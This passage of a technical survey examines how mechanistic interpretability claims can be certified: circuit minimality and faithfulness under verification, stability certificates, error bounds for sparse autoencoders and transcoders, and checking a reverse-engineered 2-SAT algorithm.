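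The usual greedy search starts with the full network and considers each component once, removing it if the circuit stays faithful. If it considers v₆ first, it removes v₆ but keeps the other five components, because removing any one of them changes the output. It returns those five even though one component would be enough. Repeating the pass until no component can be removed guarantees local minimality, but the number of checks can grow with the square of the number of components. A binary search guarantees quasi-minimality with only a logarithmic number of checks.

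The same problem can occur in ReLU networks. On [0, 1], the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x returns x. Replacing the output of either ReLU alone with zero changes the network's output, but replacing both leaves it unchanged.

### When a larger circuit is always at least as good

The greedy search fails in these examples because adding components to a faithful circuit can make it unfaithful. A test of faithfulness is monotonic if this can never happen. The test for sufficient explanations in the last section is monotonic, since fixing more features can't create a counterexample.

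With a monotonic test, the greedy search always returns a subset-minimal circuit. Suppose the final circuit contained a smaller faithful circuit without component c. When the search tested whether to remove c, every component of the smaller circuit was still present. By monotonicity, removing c would have left a faithful circuit, so the search would have removed it.

Fixed patches don't give a monotonic test, but Hadad and colleagues prove that the combined check is monotonic under two conditions. The region Z′ that supplies the patches must contain the region Z of inputs, and the set of activations over Z′ must be closed under concatenation. Closure means that if one input produces certain activations in some components and another input produces certain activations in the others, some input in Z′ produces both sets together.

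Under these conditions, adding a component to the circuit replaces its patched value with the value it has on z. That value was already one of the possible patches, and by closure it can be combined with any patch for the remaining components. The larger circuit therefore can't produce any output that the smaller one couldn't, so its worst error can't be higher.

Closure is a strict condition, and even the two-neuron network violates it. Let Z and Z′ both consist of [−1, −0.9] and [0.9, 1]. The empty circuit returns |z′| where the network returns |z|, so its error is at most 0.1. If we add the first neuron to the circuit and take z = 1 and z′ = −1, that neuron contributes 1 and the patched value of the second also contributes 1, so the circuit returns 2 instead of 1. The larger circuit is worse because patching can turn on both neurons at once, which no single input does.

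In a deeper network, the first layer's activations determine the second layer's. If the first-layer activations from any input could occur with the second-layer activations from any other, the second layer would have to be constant over the region. Trained networks will rarely meet this condition, so we can't assume that the greedy search returns a subset-minimal circuit in practice. The robustness guarantees still hold, because the verifier checks them directly for the final circuit.

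### Blocking sets

Even a subset-minimal circuit may be larger than necessary, as v₂ and v₄ show. To find the smallest circuit without trying every circuit, Hadad and colleagues look for blocking sets, which are groups of components from which every faithful circuit must include at least one.

Suppose neurons A, B and D each copy an input X, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 when A is 1 and at least one of B and D is 1. When neurons outside the circuit are set to 0, a circuit is faithful if it contains A and either B or D. The minimal blocking sets are {A} and {B, D}. A faithful circuit must include at least one neuron from each set, so it needs at least two neurons, and A and B are enough.

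In general, for a monotonic test, the smallest set that contains something from every blocking set is a smallest faithful circuit. If it weren't faithful, the components outside it would form a blocking set that it contains nothing from. Likewise, the smallest set that contains something from every faithful circuit is a smallest blocking set.

The algorithm removes single components from the full network, then pairs, then triples, and records the removals that break faithfulness. A solver then finds the smallest set of components that includes at least one from each recorded removal. If the verifier certifies that set as faithful, it is a smallest circuit. Otherwise, its size is a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit. The solver's problem is NP-complete, but modern solvers can often handle it.

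All of this depends on monotonicity. In the XOR network, removing any one of v₁ to v₅ breaks the full network, so the algorithm would record five blocking sets of one component each. It would then return all five components as the smallest circuit, although v₁ alone is faithful.

The researchers tested the method on a small digit classifier, with one image per circuit and removals of up to three neurons. Each image needed thousands of verification queries, which they ran in parallel. No circuit was smaller than the bound, and some greedy circuits matched it. The verifier certified some of the solver's sets as faithful.

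### What certification adds in practice

The main experiments used handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10), traffic signs (GTSRB) and TaxiNet, a set of synthetic runway images from which a network predicts a number for steering an aircraft. The components were neurons for MNIST and convolutional filters for the other datasets. Each circuit had to match the network on three images. For the classifiers, all three came from the same class.

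Hadad and colleagues ran the same greedy search twice, first checking only the three images and then using α,β-CROWN to check a small region around each. Both searches patched in zeros. In the table, "passed" is the share of sampled circuits that were input-robust over those regions. All the certified circuits are robust by construction.

| Dataset (components) | Largest change per pixel | Sampled circuits that passed | Average size, sampled | Average size, certified | Time to certify |
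|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (72) | 0.015 | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| MNIST (34) | 0.01 | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 612 s |
| GTSRB (48) | 0.001 | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet (8) | 0.005 | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 180 s |

The sampled search took 0.23 seconds on CIFAR-10, so certification was about 13,000 times slower there. It usually kept a few more components. On MNIST, the certified circuits contained an average of 4.1 neurons that the sampled ones lacked, and lacked 0.8 that the sampled ones had. (The paper sometimes gives the MNIST network 31 neurons, but its layers of 13, 11 and 10 add up to 34.)

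The comparison puts sampling at a disadvantage, because three images are a very small test. A circuit that had to match the network on hundreds of images might well pass more often. But the result shows that a circuit can match the network on one input and still differ from it on inputs very close by.

The guarantee is sound only within the chosen region of inputs, and a larger region can require a circuit that is nearly the whole network. When the researchers allowed changes of 0.05 per pixel on MNIST, none of the sampled circuits passed, and the certified circuits kept an average of 28.8 of the 34 neurons. On TaxiNet, doubling the allowed change to 0.01 raised the certified size to 7.9 of 8 filters.

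For classifiers, the main criterion also covers only the score of the correct class, which must stay within 2 of the network's score on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and within 5 on GTSRB. The other scores are unconstrained, so a certified circuit could still predict a different class from the network. On MNIST, the researchers also tried a criterion that required the winning class to keep at least half its original lead over the runner-up. This was easier to meet, with certified circuits averaging 12.0 neurons instead of 15.8. Of the sampled circuits, 73 per cent passed, nearly four times as many as under the main criterion.

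For patching-robustness, the researchers compared circuits found with zeros or averages patched in against circuits certified for a range of patches.

| Dataset | Passed, zeros | Passed, averages | Size, zeros | Size, averages | Size, certified | Time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.4% | 33.3% | 65.1 | 64.1 | 65.6 | 5,409 s |
| MNIST | 58.0% | 55.7% | 20.0 | 19.2 | 17.0 | 715 s |
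| GTSRB | 38.0% | 40.5% | 32.6 | 33.4 | 34.3 | 2,907 s |
| TaxiNet | 57.1% | 63.3% | 5.8 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 176 s |

The CIFAR-10 circuits keep about 65 of 72 filters, partly because the tolerance here was 0.1 instead of 2. The verifier timed out on 31 per cent of the CIFAR-10 robustness checks, and the percentages exclude those cases.

On MNIST, the certified circuits are smaller than the ones found with zeros, even though they meet a stronger requirement. This is probably because patches from nearby inputs carry part of the answer, as in the two-neuron example. The sizes fit this explanation, since the certified circuits needed 11.3 neurons with patches from inputs within 0.005 of the original and 23.2 with patches from up to 0.05 away.

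These networks are very small by current standards. The MNIST network has 10,479 weights and biases, and none of the four is a language model. Hadad and colleagues expect their method to work on larger networks as verifiers improve.

### A stable circuit may disagree with the model

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) certifies circuits in much larger networks, including GPT-2 small and the image classifier ResNet-101, but it certifies their stability rather than their match to the whole network. Discovery methods find a circuit using a concept dataset, such as 50 photographs of crocodiles, and may return a different circuit if someone swaps a few photographs. The certificate limits how much such edits can change the circuit.

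The method wraps around any discovery algorithm:

1. Make 1,000 random subsets of the dataset by deleting each example with probability p.
2. Run the discovery algorithm on each subset.
3. Include a component if more than a share τ of the runs selected it, exclude it if more than τ rejected it, and otherwise abstain. Components on which the method abstains stay out of the circuit.

If somebody edits r examples, a random subset avoids all of them with probability pʳ, and the edit then makes no difference. It can therefore change the share of runs that select a component by at most 1 − pʳ. A component above τ keeps its majority as long as τ − (1 − pʳ) is at least 1/2, which gives

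r ≤ log(1.5 − τ) / log p.

With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, the setting for images, this allows one edit. Raising p to 0.99 allows 59 edits, but each run then uses only about 1 per cent of the examples, or one prompt on average for a language task with 100 prompts. The method estimates the true selection rates from the 1,000 runs, and the guarantee holds with 99.9 per cent confidence.

The theorem states that a rerun on the edited dataset would make the same decision about every certified component, which is slightly more than its proof supports. The proof shows only that the majority vote can't flip. One edit might still reduce the share of runs that select a component from 96 per cent to 56 per cent, and a rerun with τ = 0.95 would then leave that component out.

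The certificate does not test whether the circuit matches the network. A discovery algorithm that returned the same ten neurons for any data would be perfectly stable. A less artificial example is the network |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with 50 positive numbers as the concept dataset and an algorithm that keeps the neuron with the highest average activation. The algorithm selects ReLU(x) on practically every subset, and including one negative number wouldn't change that. The method would therefore certify ReLU(x) as the circuit, even though its output differs from the network's on every negative input.

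The results show the same thing on a larger scale. In the table, accuracy on images is the share of pictures of a class that its circuit recognises when zeros are patched in for all components outside the circuit. The two sizes are the shares of components kept in the most accurate ordinary and certified circuits.

| Test | Full model | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit | Sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
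| ImageNet photographs | 78% | 83% | 95% | 70% and 34% |
| Objects in unusual settings (OOD-CV) | 20% | 73% | 93% | 40% and 27% |
| Photographs chosen to fool classifiers (ImageNet-A) | 7% | 60% | 94% | 40% and 34% |
| Names task, GPT-2 small | 100% | 100% | 100% | 30% and 13% |
| Harder names task with distracting text | 79% | 85% | 91% | 30% and 30% |

On ImageNet-A, the model classifies 7 per cent of the images correctly, while its certified circuits classify 94 per cent correctly. The model and circuits can agree on at most 13 per cent of the images, because both can be right on at most 7 per cent and both wrong on at most 6 per cent. The circuits therefore do not faithfully explain why the model fails on these images. Anani and colleagues take the higher accuracy as a sign that the circuits capture the concept better, which is a reasonable aim but a different one from explaining the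 model.

Even that reading needs care, because each circuit is tested only on pictures of its own class. A circuit that labelled every picture "crocodile" would score 100 per cent on crocodiles. The theorem also can't establish the researchers' conclusion that certified circuits provably reflect the concept rather than artefacts of the dataset. If every photograph of a crocodile showed water, the neurons that respond to water could be selected in every run.

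The method seems to remove some accidental features. For the class "digital watch", the neurons it abstained on tended to respond to hands and wrists, while the certified ones responded to watch faces and dials. The certified circuits also beat circuits from a simple majority vote over the same 1,000 runs, so averaging alone doesn't explain the benefit. On a vision transformer, the gain in accuracy was at most about two percentage points.

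Certification is fast because it needs no verifier and the runs can share most of their computation. On ResNet-101 it took 2.4 seconds per class, compared with 1 second for an ordinary circuit.

### Certifying claims about circuits by sampling

Statistical methods can certify claims about what a circuit does inside a large model. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) gives confidence intervals for how well a circuit or other abstraction matches a network under interventions, and applies them to GPT-2 small on the names task. The intervals remain valid if researchers check results as they arrive and stop when they have enough evidence. They also show when an apparent difference between two discovery methods could be due to chance.

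*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) calculates how many interventions such a certificate needs. He, Wu and colleagues copy the activations of a set of attention heads from a run on one prompt into a run on another, and count how often the answer changes to match the copied activations. A typical claim is that some set of at most three heads changes the answer this way more than 90 per cent of the time.

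For a set with true success rate μ and a threshold τ below it, each trial provides on average

D = μ log(μ/τ) + (1 − μ) log((1 − μ)/(1 − τ))

of evidence that the rate exceeds τ. A certificate that is wrong with probability at most α, and that is sure to succeed eventually when the claim is true, needs at least log(1/α)/D trials on average. With α = 0.05 and τ = 0.9, that is about 180 trials if the true rate is 0.95, but about 5,200 if it is 0.91. The closer the circuit is to the threshold, the more the certificate costs.

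He and colleagues registered 223 claims about circuits and a refusal mechanism in seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, and certified 220 of them. These models are far too large for Hadad and colleagues' method, but the certificates concern success rates over sampled prompts, so a circuit could be certified even if it missed nearly all of a model's rare errors, as the circuits for the names task do.

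In some of their smaller experiments, they computed every success rate exactly, which removes sampling error. They trained 30 recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time, to track whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. All 30 were always right. But at a threshold of 0.9, the smallest set that carried the answer had two neurons in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Certifying a circuit in one of these networks therefore doesn't establish the circuit's size in another, even when their accuracy is the same.

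## Can the error of a sparse replacement network be bounded?

The certified circuits in the last section came from small image networks. A language model is too large to verify whole, but a replacement network approximates only one part of it, and that part is small enough for a verifier to compare with its replacement.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its input. In GPT-2 small, each list has 768 numbers. Each block of the model updates the lists twice. First, attention heads add information from earlier tokens. Then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network with one wide hidden layer, computes an update from each token's list separately and adds it to that list.

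Attention is fairly easy to follow because anyone can see which tokens a head draws on, but the MLP is harder because one neuron may respond to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions must then overlap, and Shi and colleagues explain that reading the activations along one direction also picks up any active features that overlap with it.

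A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the features again. For a token's list h, it computes

SAE(h) = D·φ(Eh + b) + c ≈ h.

The encoder E has one row per feature, so Eh + b gives every feature a score. The activation function φ sets most scores to zero. Each column of the decoder D is one feature's direction, and the output is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by that feature's activation. Some autoencoders use ReLU for φ. Others use JumpReLU, which returns zero up to a threshold and leaves larger scores unchanged, or TopK, which keeps only the K largest scores. A widely used autoencoder for GPT-2 has 24,576 features for an activation vector of 768 numbers.

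A transcoder has the same formula but a different target, the output of the MLP:

TC(h) = D·φ(Eh + b) + c ≈ MLP(h).

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders to minimise

‖MLP(h) − TC(h)‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …),

where z₁, z₂ and so on are the feature activations and λ sets how much accuracy to give up for sparsity. Training lowers the average of this quantity over ordinary text, so it puts no limit on the worst error.

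Transcoders make circuits easier to trace. Between two autoencoders, one feature affects another through all the neurons of an MLP, and the size of the effect changes with the input. Between two transcoders, the direct contribution of feature i to a later feature j is

zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ),

where dᵢ is the decoder direction of feature i and eⱼ is the encoder row of feature j. Only zᵢ depends on the input, and the other factor comes straight from the weights. Dunefsky and colleagues used a similar product to find which word pieces directly activate a feature in GPT-2's first layer. The top ones were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature probably detects surnames, mostly Polish ones. They reached this reading without looking at any text that activates the feature.

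Researchers now commonly analyze models through sparse replacement networks. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for example, builds its circuits from transcoders with 163,840 features per layer. But conclusions from such a circuit apply to the model only as far as the transcoders match the MLPs they replace.

A sparse replacement network can match the original model poorly. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer language model with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to every later layer as well as their own. On prompts where the original model was right but not very confident, the new model chose the same next token half the time. For any single prompt, researchers can make the outputs match exactly by adding the error back as a constant at each layer and freezing the attention pattern, but Ameisen and colleagues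 point out that the mechanisms may still differ.

A cross-layer transcoder may have the wrong mechanism even if it needs no correction. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a test on a small logical network whose steps were known in advance. The transcoder reproduced the network's behaviour but replaced a circuit of several steps with a sum of one-step circuits. Common sparsity penalties can reward this replacement.

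### Verifying one layer

Ladner and Althoff set out to bound the error over a region instead of correcting it for one prompt. Their condition, δ-equivalence, requires that for every h in a region H and every coordinate j,

|hⱼ − SAE(h)ⱼ| ≤ δ for an autoencoder, or |MLP(h)ⱼ − TC(h)ⱼ| ≤ δ for a transcoder.

H is the smallest box that contains the model's activations at a target word across paraphrases of a sentence, so each coordinate has its own range.

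They then join the MLP and the transcoder into a difference network, which resembles the siamese encoding for circuits but subtracts one output from the other. For an autoencoder, the input replaces the MLP's output.

The obstacle is the width of the replacement. A zonotope needs a new noise symbol for every feature that φ might switch on or off. Written out in full for GPT-2's 24,576 features, it could take about 620 million numbers. Ladner and Althoff avoid building it:

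1. They compute the range of each feature's score over the box. The scores are linear in h, so interval arithmetic gives these ranges exactly.
2. From each range they get a slope m, an offset t and an error r, so that φ(z) always lies within r of mz + t.
3. They multiply the decoder, the slopes and the encoder together into one matrix M with 768 rows and 768 columns. The autoencoder's output is then Mh plus a constant, with an error in coordinate j of at most |Dⱼ₁|r₁ + |Dⱼ₂|r₂ + ….
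4. They subtract this from h, or from a similar enclosure of the MLP, and take the largest possible value in any coordinate.

Adding up the features' errors in step 3 loses no precision here, because δ limits each coordinate separately. The shortcut divides the time and memory needed for the wide layer by the ratio of features to dimensions, which is 32 for GPT-2. Checking one layer for one sentence took a median of 1.4 minutes on a laptop. The proof assistant Lean has checked that the added steps are sound.

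An autoencoder with one input and two features shows how the method works:

SAE(h) = ReLU(h − 0.2) − ReLU(−h − 0.2).

Neither feature is active when h is within 0.2 of zero. Outside that range, the output is 0.2 too close to zero, so the true worst error on [−1, 1] is 0.2. Both scores range from −1.2 to 0.8, which gives m = 0.4, t = 0.24 and r = 0.24. Together, the two features give M = 0.8, their offsets cancel, and their errors add up to 0.48. The difference h − SAE(h) is therefore within 0.48 of 0.2h, so the method proves an error bound of δ = 0.68.

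That bound is sound but more than three times the true error. On [0.3, 1], where the first feature is always on and the second always off, the same method proves δ = 0.2 exactly. The looseness comes from features that might be either on or off. In the autoencoder for GPT-2's layer 6, an average of 74 features were active on the original sentence, but 8,433 could be active somewhere in the box.

### An attack below and a proof above

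The smallest δ for which the claim is true, δ*, usually takes too much computation to find exactly, so Ladner and Althoff bound it. An attack searches the box for a point with a large error, which gives a lower bound, and the verifier gives an upper bound. In the two-feature example, this would give 0.2 ≤ δ* ≤ 0.68.

To find the best upper bound, they first try to prove δ = 100 with the verifier. They halve δ after each success and double it after each failure. Once they have one success and one failure, they try the geometric mean of the two values. For example, if the proof succeeds at 50 and fails at 25, the next attempt is √(25 × 50), or about 35. They stop after 12 attempts. A failed attempt doesn't raise the lower bound, because the verifier may have run out of time.

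For the autoencoder at GPT-2's layer 1, Ladner and Althoff proved a typical δ below 1, which is about as much as the paraphrases changed the residual stream. The error grew in later layers. The attacks also found larger errors there, so a weak verifier can't be the whole explanation. The error also grew with depth in the other models. Ladner and Althoff suspect that later layers make more complex connections that the replacements don't capture. But δ is an absolute error, so it doesn't show whether the later replacements are also worse relative to the size of the activations. Transcoders generally had larger errors than autoencoders, presumably because reproducing an MLP's computation is harder than copying an input.

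The autoencoder for Llama 3.2 1B uses TopK to keep only the 32 highest-scoring of its 131,072 features, so whether one feature is on depends on the scores of the others. The method computes a range for the 32nd-largest score. A feature whose score is always above that range is on, one whose score is always below it is off, and the rest are undecided. At most 32 features can be on at once, so the method only has to allow for the largest few contributions from the undecided ones. The table gives median results for layer 1.

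| Paraphrases | Undecided features | Error found by attack | Proved bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| One synonym | 5,336 | 0.055 | 0.225 |
| Synonyms for all earlier content words | 100,559 | 0.097 | 0.727 |
| Sentence rewritten by a language model | 131,037 | 0.187 | 1.935 |

JumpReLU, which the Gemma autoencoders use, is also hard to enclose, because its output jumps from zero to the threshold and the enclosure has to cover that jump. Ladner and Althoff conclude that people who want verified replacement networks should design them with verification in mind.

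### Which features survive a paraphrase

A safety auditor would normally look at the most active features rather than the reconstruction error, so Ladner and Althoff compared the 20 most active features before and after paraphrasing. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. The table shows the lowest overlap in any layer for the five model families.

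| Model | Autoencoder, one synonym | Autoencoder, rewritten | Transcoder, one synonym | Transcoder, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.37 | 0.12 | not tested | not tested |

An overlap of 0.27 means that eight or nine of the 20 features stayed the same, and 0.05 means that about two did. These are the worst overlaps that attacks found near the paraphrases. The attacks search the whole box, including combinations of coordinates that perhaps no paraphrase produces, so an ordinary one-word change may disturb the features much less. The same caution applies to the paper's main example, in which features with biological labels disappear from the top eight for the word "culture" and only three of the original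 eight remain.

An attack can't rule out an even lower overlap, but the score ranges from step 1 of the verification can. A feature is certain to stay among the top K if fewer than K other features could ever reach its lowest score. Suppose K = 2 and four features have these ranges:

- A: 5 to 6
- B: 3 to 5.5
- C: 2 to 4
- D: 0 to 1

Only B can reach A's lowest score, so A always stays in the top two. Both A and C can reach B's lowest score, so B might drop out of the top two.

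If S is the set of certain survivors, the old and new top-K sets share at least |S| features. Together they then contain at most 2K − |S| different features, so the overlap is at least

|S| / (2K − |S|).

In the example this is 1/3, which is exactly the overlap if C replaces B. With K = 20, the guaranteed overlap is 3/37 (about 0.08) for three survivors and 2/38 (about 0.05) for two. The test may miss some survivors because it treats each feature's range separately, even though all the scores depend on the same h.

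### Retraining for a tighter bound

Ladner and Althoff retrained the autoencoder for GPT-2's layer 6 with a loss that also penalises the size of the enclosure. This verification-aware training reduced the median proved bound by about 90 per cent. The autoencoder also became sparser, with an average of 14 active features per input instead of 74.

The tighter bound is still vacuous compared with how much the activations vary over the region. Its median was about 50, and it was above 870 for a quarter of the test sentences. In the median case, however, no activation in the box was more than 0.69 from the centre in any coordinate. A "replacement" that ignored its input and always returned the centre of that box would therefore have δ = 0.69, far below the retrained autoencoder's bound, even though it would explain nothing and would need a different constant for every sentence.

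The improvement may also have come partly from giving up accuracy on the original sentences. With a box of the same size around every sentence, retraining cut the median bound from 320 to 95 at a radius of 0.1 but raised it from 11 to 30 at a radius of 0.01. A box that small is almost a single point, so most of the 30 is probably ordinary reconstruction error. Ladner and Althoff acknowledge a slight loss of accuracy on unchanged sentences and compare it to the known trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

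Retraining raised the guaranteed overlap too, but only two or three of the top 20 features provably survived. Ladner and Althoff attribute this to the model, which changed its next-token prediction for 21 per cent of the one-synonym paraphrases. A faithful replacement should reflect such changes. But the prediction stayed the same for the other 79 per cent, and a feature may survive even when the method can't prove it. The low guaranteed overlap could come from the model, the autoencoder or the looseness of the proof.

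A high overlap would not be conclusive either, because the first section's replacement with constant features would have an overlap of 1. The overlap is informative only when δ is also small.

### What a small δ would leave open

The proof covers every point in the box, but the box comes from a sample of paraphrases, so a new paraphrase could produce activations outside it. Each proof also covers only one layer and one position in the sentence. Ladner and Althoff propose chaining the layers together, but their boxes are still too small for this.

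Even δ = 0 doesn't determine the features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that when all the activations lie along a single line, infinitely many TopK autoencoders reconstruct them perfectly, and some pairs have almost unrelated features. Suppose the activations are positive multiples of (1, 0, 0). One autoencoder can use the directions (0.5, 0.87, 0) and (0.5, −0.87, 0), which add up to (1, 0, 0). Another can use (0.5, 0, 0.87) and (0.5, 0, −0.87), which have the same sum. Both are exact, but each feature of one has a cosine similarity of only 0.25 with each feature of the other. This may partly explain why autoencoders trained from different random seeds often learn different features.

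The features that do recur may simply be reproducing individual MLP neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found many features that closely match a single MLP neuron in the 13 public transcoders they studied. In several models, these account for more than half of all feature activations in late layers. The other features varied more between training runs and didn't match how the MLP responds to small changes in its input.

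A smaller reconstruction error doesn't always make a better replacement. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons of an MLP and added a trained linear correction. This reproduced the MLP's output less accurately than transcoders did, but it changed the model's predictions less. Researchers have to run the remaining layers to find out whether an error affects the model's predictions.

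### A certificate for the model's average loss

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, bound this error with a statistical certificate. They replace the activations at one layer with an autoencoder's reconstruction, run the rest of the model as usual, and measure how well it predicts text. Their loss is the average surprise per token, in bits. They average each prediction with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary so that no single mistake can make the loss infinite.

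They first run the autoencoder on separate calibration text and collect every feature that appears among the 64 most active. The test text then provides three measurements:

- R̂ is the loss of the patched model when it can use only features from this pool.
- ĝ is the average absolute difference between the losses of the original model and the patched model with all features available.
- η̂ is the share of test samples that need a feature from outside the pool.

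With probability at least 1 − p, the original model's average loss on text from the same source is at most

R̂ + ĝ + Lη̂ + 2L√(ln(3/p)/2N) + L√(ln(6/p)/2N),

where N is the number of test samples and L is the width of the range of possible losses. The two square roots allow for sampling error. They come from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded measurements is likely to be from the true mean.

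For layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, with 10,000 samples and p = 0.05, R̂ is 6.21 bits, ĝ is 0.92, the term for missing features is 0.05 and the allowance for sampling is 0.75. The bound is their total, 7.92 bits. A uniform guess among all the tokens in Llama's vocabulary has a loss of 16.97 bits, so the bound isn't vacuous by that standard.

Testing the model directly gives a much tighter bound on its loss but doesn't involve the autoencoder. The bound that uses the autoencoder is useful because a poor reconstruction makes it worse. The table gives the results in bits, with 95 per cent confidence for each bound.

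| Model | Test samples | Loss of the model | Loss when patched | Bound from direct testing | Bound through the autoencoder | Uniform guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2,000 | 7.19 | 7.39 | 7.62 | 9.18 | 15.62 |
| Gemma-2B | 3,008 | 5.94 | 6.41 | 6.34 | 8.34 | 17.97 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5,008 | 5.30 | 6.21 | 5.59 | 8.24 | 16.97 |

The sample sizes are the first at which a stricter bound, which holds for all possible pools of the same size at once, fell below the uniform guess. The researchers found these sizes by checking the results repeatedly, so the 95 per cent figure doesn't account for the choice of sample size.

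A uniform guess is also a very low standard. The gap ĝ is at least as large as the rise in loss, so with enough data the certificate for Llama can succeed only if the patched model's loss is below about 11.1 bits, halfway between the original model's 5.3 and the uniform guess's 17. A replacement could therefore add almost six bits per token to the loss and still pass. At layer 20, the certificate was non-vacuous even though the patched model's most likely token matched the original's only 36 per cent of the time.

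Layers 4, 8, 12 and 16 of Llama-3-8B still failed. The measured terms alone exceeded the loss of a uniform guess, so more test data could not help. At layer 4 the patched model agreed with the original on under 1 per cent of tokens, compared with 67 per cent at layer 30. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal traced the errors through the following blocks. Errors from early layers grew sharply within a block or two, while errors from late layers started smaller and hardly grew. The choice of layer made much less difference in GPT-2 Small.

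This may not contradict Ladner and Althoff's finding that later layers have larger errors. They measured the error in the activations, while Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal measured its effect on the predictions, and an error in an early layer passes through more of the model. The two papers also used different Llama models and autoencoders. The early layers may look worse than they should, because the autoencoders for Llama-3-8B normally keep 192 features and the test kept only 64.

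The certificate applies to short passages of English web text. It stayed non-vacuous when the researchers replaced 15 per cent of the tokens with random ones and recalculated it, but became vacuous for completely random sequences. Like any bound on an average, it allows large errors on rare inputs.

The guarantee in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concerns how well newly fitted linear readouts work on the reconstruction. It doesn't imply that the model's own later layers can use the reconstruction, or that a labelled concept is represented in a few features.

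Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's bound, like a proof of δ-equivalence, doesn't depend on what the features mean, because every term in it is a loss, a count or an allowance for sampling. Two autoencoders that reconstruct the activations exactly, like the pair with a cosine similarity of 0.25, produce the same patched model and therefore the same loss. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal therefore exclude the meaning of features from the paper's scope. They also drop the aim of an earlier version, *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026), which presented the same decomposition as an account of why language models work well on new text.

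They also shuffled the features once at random, so that each activation went to the wrong feature, while keeping the number and size of the activations the same. The loss gap rose sharply in all three models, so the learned directions matter for reconstruction. But, as they point out, a dictionary of features that no human could interpret might be just as sensitive to shuffling.

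## Can a reverse-engineered algorithm be checked as an abstract interpretation?

A reverse-engineered algorithm is a stronger claim about a network than an error bound, because it also specifies what each part of the network computes. *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024), the first version of *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, uses the maps α and γ from abstract interpretation to test such claims one step at a time.

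### Two programs with matching steps

The method treats the network N as a program with n steps, f₁ to fₙ, which are usually its layers or blocks. The proposed algorithm is a second program with matching steps, p₁ to pₙ. Both start from the same input x. Let Fᵢ(x) be the network's activations after i steps, Pᵢ(x) the algorithm's values after i steps, and Rᵢ the rest of the network, so that Rᵢ(Fᵢ(x)) = N(x).

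The map αᵢ translates the network's activations after step i into the algorithm's values, and γᵢ translates the algorithm's values back into activations. Each of the four axioms must hold at every step with probability at least 1 − ε, for inputs from a fixed distribution.

| Axiom | Condition | Typical failure it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | αᵢ(Fᵢ(x)) = Pᵢ(x) | Errors that build up over several steps |
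| Component equivalence | αᵢ(Fᵢ(x)) = pᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(Fᵢ₋₁(x))) | A wrong description of one step |
| Prefix replaceability | Rᵢ(γᵢ(Pᵢ(x))) = N(x) | An algorithm whose first i steps can't stand in for the network's |
| Component replaceability | Rᵢ(γᵢ(pᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(Fᵢ₋₁(x))))) = N(x) | A description of one step that the later layers can't use |

To check prefix equivalence, researchers run the network and the algorithm from the input and compare them after step i. For component equivalence, they give the algorithm the network's own activations from just before step i, so that earlier mistakes don't affect the comparison. They test the replaceability axioms by intervening on the network, as in causal abstraction and causal scrubbing. They translate the algorithm's result back into activations, run the rest of the network, and compare the final answers.

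The equivalence axioms can hold for a value that the network never uses. Suppose two neurons, A and B, both copy an input X that is 0 or 1, and the output depends only on A. Someone might propose an algorithm in which B carries X to the output. If α reads B, both equivalence axioms hold. But if γ writes X into B and leaves A at 0, the network always returns 0, so replaceability fails whenever X is 1.

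Replaceability can also miss a mistake, because it compares only final answers. An algorithm might misread one clause of a logical formula and still give the right answer. Prefix equivalence would detect that error.

### A network that solves 2-SAT

A 2-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each joining two variables or negated variables with "or". The task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false makes every clause true. For example, "a or b" and "not a or b" are both true when b is true. Adding "a or not b" and "not a or not b" makes the formula unsatisfiable, because each of the four assignments makes a clause false.

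Palumbo and colleagues used 2-SAT formulas with ten clauses and five variables. The network's first block parses the formula into clauses, and its second evaluates the formula under different assignments. This is practical because five variables have only 32 assignments. Textbook algorithms instead solve 2-SAT efficiently by following implications between the variables.

The proposed algorithm has the same two steps. After the first block, α maps the activations to a list of clauses, and γ maps a list of clauses back to activations. The researchers described the second block with decision trees, which reach a result by asking yes-or-no questions, such as whether a particular assignment satisfies the formula. The trees are readable, but they were fitted to data, so how well they match the network must be tested.

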